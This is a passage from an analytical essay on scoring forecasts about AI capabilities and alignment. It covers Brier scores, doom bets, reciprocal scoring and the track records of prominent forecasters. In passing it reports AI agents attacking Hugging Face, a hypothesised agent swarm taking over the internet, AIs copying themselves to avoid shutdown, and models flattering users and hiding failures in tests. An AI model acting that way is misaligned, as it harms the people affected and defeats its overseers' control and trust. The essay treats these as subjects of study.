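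Amodei's warning is hard to check. He calls it "my worry", gives no probability, and says only that a swarm "could be capable" of the attack. He imagines agents about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more powerful, so his scenario requires only an increase in capability. If September 2027 passes without a takeover of the internet, he might still have been right, because the capability could exist without any swarm using it, or because companies took precautions after he spoke. Evaluators could partly test the warning by releasing a swarm into a sealed simulation of a large network, but they would first have to agree on how realistic the simulation needed to be.

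OpenAI has given the clearest date, but so far it has judged its own progress. It says that "according to our measurements" it met an earlier goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, it reports that people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Whether that counts as an intern depends on how much direction an intern is allowed. The 2028 goal is even vaguer, since OpenAI describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, which its present agents arguably do already.

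The post also contains the verdict that OpenAI "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". No outcome could prove this wrong, since it is true unless success is guaranteed.

Coxon's statement is about what developers believe, so an anonymous survey could check it straight away. People often mistake it for his own prediction. He also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private. The same survey could test that by comparing their answers with their public statements.

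Of the five speakers, only Hubinger gives a probability, and his is a lower limit. "More than 10%" covers both 11% and 99%, which would receive very different scores for accuracy.

Axios called the Anthropic warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". This is roughly true of the extinction forecasts, but too strong for what Hubinger said about Anthropic's plans or what Coxon said about his colleagues. A bigger difficulty is that the two claims that can be checked soonest are both about capability. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028, people will know that the deadline for alignment is close, but not whether alignment methods are ready.

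### The Brier score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25.

If one person gives OpenAI a 70% chance of meeting its 2028 target and another gives it 20%, their Brier scores will be 0.09 and 0.64 if OpenAI succeeds, or 0.49 and 0.04 if it fails.

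The squaring makes honesty the best policy. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Without the squaring, it would pay to exaggerate. Someone who believed 70% would expect an average error of 0.42 if they said 70%, but only 0.30 if they said 100%.

This method fails for forecasts of extinction. If AI killed everyone by 2036, a 10% forecast would score 0.81 and a 1% forecast 0.98, so the more worried forecaster would have the better score, but nobody would be alive to calculate it. In every future where someone can calculate the scores, o is 0 and the score is p². The lowest forecast then gets the best score, so a forecaster who cared only about their reputation would say 0% whatever they believed. The temptation is slight for someone who believes 10%, because giving that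 number adds only 0.01 to their score, but someone who believes 95% would add about 0.90 by saying so.

### What another decade of survival would show

Survival is still evidence, and its strength depends on which forecasts are being compared. A 1% forecast implies a 99% chance of surviving the decade, and a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower forecast by 1.1 to 1. A listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right would end up 52% confident in the lower one.

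For forecasts of 10% and 95%, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18 to 1, so the same listener would end up 95% confident in the 10% forecast. If humanity survives to September 2036, that will be strong evidence against a 95% forecast of extinction, but almost no evidence about whether Hubinger was too pessimistic. At 1.1 to 1 per decade, it would take about 300 years to separate 1% from 10% as clearly.

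A conditional claim can't be tested if its condition is never met. One person might think a superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, while another puts the chance at 10%. If nobody has built one by 2036, our survival favors neither estimate. If somebody has built one and everyone is still alive long afterwards, that outcome is 18 times as likely under the 10% estimate as under the 95% estimate. A pessimist who also predicted superintelligence by 2030 might have been wrong about the date, but that is a separate forecast about capability.

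Some philosophers and scientists would distrust even the 18, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that although life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, this doesn't show that sterilising disasters are rare. However common such disasters were, any observers would have to be in a place that had escaped them.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and not in itself on whether they could easily have had different evidence. He imagines a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him very little about the diet, because he went looking for survivors. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good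 evidence that the diet was healthy.

People living through the next decade are much more like the second group. They were alive when Hubinger gave his estimate, and nobody will have selected them because they survived the decade. Thomas also imagines an observer safely watching Earth from Mars. She should think fatal disasters less likely the longer life on Earth lasts, and he argues that someone on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate. Unlike the person on Earth, she would still exist if a disaster had ended life there, but Thomas concludes that this shouldn't change the estimate. His reply seems convincing, at least for a single decade that began with everyone already alive.

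### Bets on the end of the world

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether misaligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. Because a pessimist who won could never collect, Caplan, the optimist, paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date (Caplan 2017).

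These terms are clear, but readers can learn very little from the bet about what either man believes. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below that. If he could otherwise have earned 2%, the bet made sense for him as long as he put the chance of losing his money below about 35%, so readers can't tell whether he put it at 30% or one in a billion.

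The bet is even weaker evidence of what the pessimist believes. One commenter asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. Anyone who could borrow at under 5.5% should have taken a loan instead, however sure they were of doom. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive.

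Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn took $250 in exchange for repaying $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. Borrowing at more than 19% a year is expensive, so Colbourn probably wasn't betting to make money. He has also made a larger bet with someone else. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes that bet, which runs to the end of 2027. The optimist paid in advance by donating to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn had put the chance of doom at around 90% if human-level AI arrives. Money that might help prevent a disaster is worth more before it happens, so he had a good reason to want the payment early.

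Caplan adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years. That might be a fair test of someone who is 90% sure of doom by 2030. But someone with Hubinger's 10% estimate would still see a 90% chance of having to repay the debt, so the fact that he hasn't borrowed massively isn't evidence that he is insincere.

Bets work better when either side could collect its winnings. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made that August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds the break-even probability is 20%, so the first side presumably puts the chance above that and the second side below it,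 and the stakes are large enough to suggest that both sides are sincere.

That bet is about what AI can do for the economy, and alignment could be going well or badly whoever wins. But Hubinger and Leike could bet on the sabotage test in the same way.

### Questions on which opponents expect to differ

Another approach is to ask people who disagree about the distant future to find something nearer on which they also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

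The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

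The project also produced about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds. Participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, and then said what they would think about catastrophe if the answer turned out to be yes. The researchers worked out the forecasts for "no" from those answers. These are the medians for five of the questions:

| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned, skeptics | Concerned group's risk after yes, after no | Skeptics' risk after yes, after no |
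|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show AIs seeking things useful for almost any goal, such as resources | 65%, 14% | 21%, 21% | 0.15%, 0.1% |
| An "alignment solution" appears | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
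| The median superforecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |

A question can settle an argument only if the two sides expect different answers and the answer would change their views. The two groups clearly disagree on the second question, but neither would change its view of catastrophe much whatever the answer. One participant complained that forecasts on it were "extremely sensitive" to who was judging, which is a good reason to name the judge in advance. The third question comes closest to a verdict on pace, and its answer matters a great deal to the concerned group. But both groups gave it 5%, so the answer can't show that one of them forecast better.

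The METR question comes closest to doing both jobs, and it is one of the best the project found. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The change is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon put it above 1%. Those cases alone would raise their average expected forecast above 0.1%.

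The last two questions are about whether people each group trusts will have changed their minds by 2030. They were among the most informative questions for either group, which is a little awkward for anyone hoping to replace verdicts with evidence. The researchers think participants would probably treat such a change as a sign of new information rather than simply copy it. But if the concerned group is waiting for respected alignment researchers to change their minds, and those researchers are watching each other, a shared mistake could last a long time.

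Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the skeptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can't do much to settle that difference.

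The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and they spent about ten minutes on most of the individual questions. It also took place more than three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory had, so it would be worth asking all 22 participants the same questions again.

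### Scoring forecasters against each other

Even when a question will never be resolved, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict other forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends this method, called reciprocal scoring, as a supplement to ordinary scoring for long-range questions. It puts good forecasters into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's error.

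If each team expects the other to work hard and aim for the truth, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares this to a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they want to agree but can't consult each other.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases for the end of that month. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told the Brier group that they would be judged by Brier score, the reciprocal group that they would be judged by how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and the unscored group that accuracy would not count. The main measure was in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, with lower scores being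 better. The medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the unscored group, and the first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but better than the unscored group.

This result is encouraging for questions that events settle within a month. Alignment is a harder case, partly because teams can agree without being right. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who must predict deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and win the same prize. The researchers' solution is to make sure everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious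 work. On extinction from AI, forecasters could already match without doing any work by choosing Hubinger's 10%, which was in the news.

Private information is an even bigger problem. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't does better to leave it out, because it won't affect the other team's answer. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other team will probably have found the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but it wouldn't work for test results from an unreleased model, which outsiders have almost no chance of seeing.

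Somebody also has to choose the forecasters. In the experiment, the reciprocal group was trying to match superforecasters who were very accurate, with a median of −0.87. Nobody knows who the equivalent people are for superintelligence, and accuracy on nearer questions doesn't seem to identify them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views on existential risk. Teams drawn from the skeptics of 2023 would presumably settle near 0.1% and teams drawn from the concerned group near 20%, and reciprocal scoring could reward both for agreeing among themselves.

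## Forecasting records of the main sources

Several people who have given verdicts on alignment have also made forecasts about AI that can now be checked. Their records could help a listener decide whom to believe, but how good a record looks can easily depend on which forecasts are included.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small independent website, logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. On their own, these results suggest that people exaggerate how fast AI is moving. But in October the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months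 of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that most people had expected too little progress. The two findings can both be right, because the predictions that attract the most attention are usually extreme, whereas Todd drew largely on surveys, which also record ordinary opinions.

A fair record includes misses as well as hits, and picks claims by some rule other than how memorable they are. It also compares each forecast with what others expected at the time. Someone who said in 2021 that AI would keep improving deserves little credit, but someone who gave a 16% chance to an event that then happened may deserve a lot if everyone else gave it 2%.

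Forecasts about capabilities also need to be counted separately from forecasts about alignment. Nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed are about capabilities. They bear on how soon the world will need good alignment methods, but hardly at all on whether those methods will work.

### Yudkowsky's misses

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He wrote most of the post after "Death with Dignity" came out, and gave five examples of what he considers failed or overconfident predictions:

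- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In 2008, debating Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to have a key insight and build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world.
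- In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the strength of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had crucial gaps.
- In 2016 he gave a central place to "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel thinks later critics showed that the theorem implies very little about this.

Only the first two have clearly failed, and Garfinkel himself calls the rest disputable. The third looks mostly wrong so far, because recent progress has taken enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. In the same debate, though, Hanson praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end. The last two are judgments about how strong some arguments were, so people who still find those arguments convincing won't count them as misses.

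Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would surely look better. He thought this was fair for someone who already gets great respect and often points to his own successes. But nobody can work out a failure rate from a list selected this way. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 90% to each of 100 claims would expect to be wrong about ten times, and a critic could write a post listing only those ten errors.

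The nanotechnology forecast is still informative because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. Both times, he was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. His defenders replied that he was barely an adult at the time, that he has disowned everything he wrote in those years, and that he called the 2001 forecast "only a guess". A disowned prediction still counts as part of his record, but visibly learning from it would be a reason to expect fewer similar mistakes. Garfinkel had not seen Yudkowsky do this, although Yudkowsky has made fun of his own 1999 forecasts. In any case, one forecast he made at 20 is weak evidence about his judgment in his forties.

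Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have often just avoided making big claims. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight.

Ngo's own suggestion was to correct for the overconfidence and then listen. Suppose the value of a project depends on some claims that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and everyone else thinks are 10% likely. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight:

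(0.3 × 0.45) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.205

That makes the project about twice as valuable as it would be at 10%, which Ngo considers a small difference for someone giving out grants. Rohin Shah replied that the differences are often much larger. Preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 to someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everybody, but in more than half of futures to someone who puts that chance below 50%.

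Ngo's emphasis on originality is useful for choosing which arguments to read, since Yudkowsky helped invent many of the important ones. But a verdict on pace is a judgment about how likely something is, so Garfinkel's question about calibration matters more when deciding how much weight to give it.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky has also beaten a well-informed opponent, Paul Christiano, on a question they both forecast in advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 at under 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as over 16%. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that a prediction market on the question should resolve to yes.

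Christiano had proposed in advance how much the result should count for. The winner's credit would be the ratio of the two probabilities:

- If AI won gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit.
- If it didn't: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

So an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One commenter thought this update was far too large for a question neither man had spent much effort on, and preferred a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and said it would be reasonable not to update very much.

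Neither forecast was good in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's Brier score was about 0.71 and Christiano's about 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A market set up for the bet was closer, standing at 58% early on before one trader pushed it down to 40%. A commenter also thought most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. Yudkowsky won because his forecast was less wrong than Christiano's. Christiano had said in advance that he was relying on intuition about a field he had never worked in.

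The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any a model had solved. In a second forecast, Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and in 2025 the models failed to solve it.

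The bet is not directly about alignment, but its outcome affects estimates of how much time is left to solve it. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. They also looked for a surprising prediction about something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but couldn't find a clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". This limits what Yudkowsky's record can show, because much of what he believes about superintelligence agrees with his opponents' views on what will happen first, and a few years of evidence rarely favors one side.

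### Leike's four-year target

Jan Leike is one of the few people who have set a target date for alignment itself. In December 2022, while at OpenAI, he published an essay explaining why he was optimistic about the company's approach to alignment. He already wanted to hand alignment research over to an AI.

In July 2023 OpenAI turned this into a project called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The project aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI said success wasn't guaranteed, and that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it was solved. That condition makes the target much easier to judge than most claims about alignment.

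Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into the four-year plan. The deadline is July 2027, about seven months away, and OpenAI will very probably miss it. The two communities are clearly not convinced now, given that Leike himself calls the problem unsolved. AI's recent results in mathematics make a late breakthrough a little harder to rule out, but mathematicians can check a proof, and there is no comparable way to check that a superintelligence would be safe.

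That would count more against Leike's optimism if the team had the promised resources than if it lacked them. Suppose his view implied a 40% chance of success in four years with the promised team and computing power, and a 10% chance without them, while MIRI's view implied 1% either way. Failure with full resources would favour MIRI's view by a factor of 0.99 / 0.60, or about 1.7. Failure without them would favour it by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. OpenAI apparently didn't provide all the promised computing power even while the team existed, so the lower figure is closer to the truth. The episode is better evidence about how far to trust a company's promise to fund safety work, which in this case was made to Leike.

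His other alignment forecast, a worried memo he wrote inside Anthropic in 2025, was by his own account too pessimistic. Two forecasts that erred in opposite directions aren't enough to show a consistent bias.

### What company leaders said would happen

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, which is fair if he meant code in general. But according to the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions that September. Within Anthropic, then, the forecast had come true by 18 months after he made it, at a company that presumably uses AI for coding more than almost anyone. (The share of code isn't the share of the work either, since somebody still has to decide what to write and whether it is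 any good.)

This fits Todd's overall finding that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's forecast was at the slow end of that range.

OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 looks better, since the company says it met it on time. But OpenAI chose the target, worked towards it and graded the result itself. Meeting such a goal shows that a company can plan its own work. It is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast about something the company doesn't control.

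OpenAI reported meeting its dated goal for capabilities, but it dissolved the team responsible for its dated goal for alignment. Alignment may be harder, or OpenAI may have put more effort into capabilities. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's success with capabilities targets will extend to alignment targets.

Vague forecasts also let two reasonable graders disagree. The Ledger counts Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues made a similar prediction for the same year, that AIs would "function more like employees", and graded it as "fairly accurate".

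### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo probably has the most impressive record of anyone who has resigned from an AI company over safety. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like", which told a story about AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three of those years:

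| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions Kokotajlo got completely right fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before. The grading is rough, since it took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, but it also rated how hard each prediction was, from things people already knew in 2021 to things with no trend to go on. Every plainly wrong prediction had at least gone beyond the expert consensus, so he wasn't failing at easy questions. One of his best predictions was the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024.

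Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right", but also lists some errors, including the date of American limits on chip exports to China. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote AI 2027, Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge of Kokotajlo's record.

Kokotajlo is harder on himself in an interview by Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He agrees that he was basically wrong about AI propaganda, which he had expected to split the internet into separate camps. He also thinks he overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, and that he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right where his predictions succeeded. His best call was the general sequence from models that predict text to chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents.

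In April 2025 he and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had forecast had changed about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they expected models to score 85% on a software-engineering test by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast.

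The 65% is an average that gives each category equal weight. Counting each prediction equally would give a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at about 70–90%. Todd considers the original forecast one of the most accurate of the period. It overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most other forecasts underestimated it.

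These are the forecasters' own grades, but *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, reached a fairly similar result. It rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April 2026. Nine weren't yet testable, and 13 were only starting to show signs of coming true. The tracker uses AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points, which makes the agreement a bit less reassuring.

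Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his success with the first essay should make her believe the second. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. AI 2027 covers fewer years, but it depends on more big changes in the technology, including an intelligence explosion, and it could be wrong about any of them.

Kokotajlo's timelines grew longer during 2025. Then, according to the tracker, his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August 2026 it was November 2027. His co-authors Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland, who share his model and much of his evidence, gave January 2029 and January 2030, both more than a year after his date. The August dates assume that developers go as fast as they can. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but someone who had simply adopted Kokotajlo's date would have had to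 revise their plans several times.

### How everyone else did

A record like Kokotajlo's stands out partly because other forecasters did badly. These are some of the forecasts that Todd compared with events:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
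| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment so far, so they weren't too low on everything.

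Eighteen months of unusually fast progress can't establish that people should listen to company leaders instead of superforecasters. Todd attributes many of his early misses to one question, whether a speed-up that began around 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had expected progress to slow down was wrong about many things at once, which is much closer to one mistake than to dozens. Leaders who always say that big advances are coming soon will look wise when progress is fast, even though the same habit would make them look foolish in a slow period. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2001 and Hinton's about radiologists are examples of such predictions failing when progress was slower than expected.

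Forecasters' accuracy also varies between slightly different questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people predicted how well AI models would score on various tests by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research, but 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking. They were too high for the software-engineering test on which AI 2027 had also overestimated scores, at 88% compared with an actual result of 81%.

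The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This doesn't contradict Todd, because the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, where knowing a lot about AI wouldn't have helped. It suggests that superforecasters' general skill is real but may not add much on a subject changing as fast as AI.

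### From capabilities to alignment

Suppose a forecaster has an excellent record on AI capabilities and says that alignment is behind. If the same skill applies to alignment, their judgment might be right 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A listener who starts at 50% would then reach:

| Chance that the skill carries over | Chance alignment is behind after hearing "behind" |
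|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% |

So the value of a record of forecasting AI capabilities depends mostly on a number that nobody has measured, though there are reasons to think that number is fairly low.

People who forecast capabilities can extend a trend line, see within months whether they were right, and adjust. Todd did this, and says his forecasts improved after he corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025. Alignment has no agreed trend line to extend. For now, "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement," as a commenter wrote on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

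Skill at forecasting AI capabilities doesn't seem to carry over very far, even to forecasting their effects. The grader of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had the impression that its technical predictions were generally more accurate than its predictions about society. A listener also can't simply follow the most accurate forecasters, because short-run accuracy is almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk.

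The *AI 2027 Tracker* finds that AI 2027's capability predictions are mostly coming true later than the scenario expected, while its predictions about safety, security and government are coming true earlier. Its main example of an early one is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario expected an AI to do this. Finding flaws is itself a capability, though a dangerous one. The example shows that the world may need good safeguards sooner than expected, but it is little evidence of whether researchers can give a model the right goals.

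A few predictions concern alignment more directly. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo expected safety researchers to invent situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, and expected people to argue about the confusing results. Collier says this "certainly happened a lot in 2025", and most people who have followed the argument over Anthropic's tests would probably agree. AI 2027 predicted that the models of late 2025 would often flatter their users and sometimes hide failures in staged tests, but that real use would produce no incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. AI Futures Project concedes that the "MechaHitler" episode may count against the prediction about real use.

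Kokotajlo and his colleagues did well on these forecasts, but the forecasts covered a period when models were still weaker than their overseers, and concerned what the models would do and what people would say about it. People who disagree completely about superintelligence could have made the same predictions. MIRI and Leike, for example, both expected models to misbehave in tests, but they disagree about whether the fixes will last.

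Records of forecasting AI capabilities still help with the other half of a verdict on pace, which is how much time is left. Suppose a listener expects adequate alignment methods in 2031 and has relied on superforecasters for a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives before then. If Todd's results persuade them to raise that to 45%, their probability that alignment will be late rises by 15 points, even though they have learned nothing new about alignment. The true change may be smaller, since AI that arrives sooner could also speed up alignment research, as Leike hopes. But a speaker who has repeatedly expected AI advances to come later than they did is a poor guide to how much time is left, even if they know a lot about alignment methods.

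Hubinger, Marks and Coxon are missing from most of this section because nobody seems to have published a forecasting score for any of them. The lack of a score doesn't count against them. As Ngo's objection implies, a person can avoid misses by never making a claim that could prove wrong, and Hubinger, at least, has put numbers on several of his beliefs.

| Source | Claims scored | Result | Bearing on alignment |
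|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Two early forecasts that Garfinkel chose because they failed; one bet | Both forecasts wrong; won the bet after giving gold over 16% | A hint of overconfidence about doom; nothing on methods |
| Leike | The four-year target; his 2025 memo | Target unmet and due in July 2027; memo too worried, by his own account | Direct, but only two claims |
| Amodei | AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | Missed in general; true inside Anthropic by September 2026 | Deadline only |
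| OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026 | Met, by its own measure | Deadline only |
| Kokotajlo | 35 predictions from 2021; AI 2027 | 19 right, 9 partly right, 7 wrong; events at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace | Mostly deadline, with a few claims about how models behave |
| Superforecasters and the public | Todd's 18 months | Too slow, by the most | Deadline only |
| AI experts | Todd's 18 months | Too slow, by less | Deadline only |
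| Company leaders as a group | Todd's 18 months | Slightly too fast | Deadline only |

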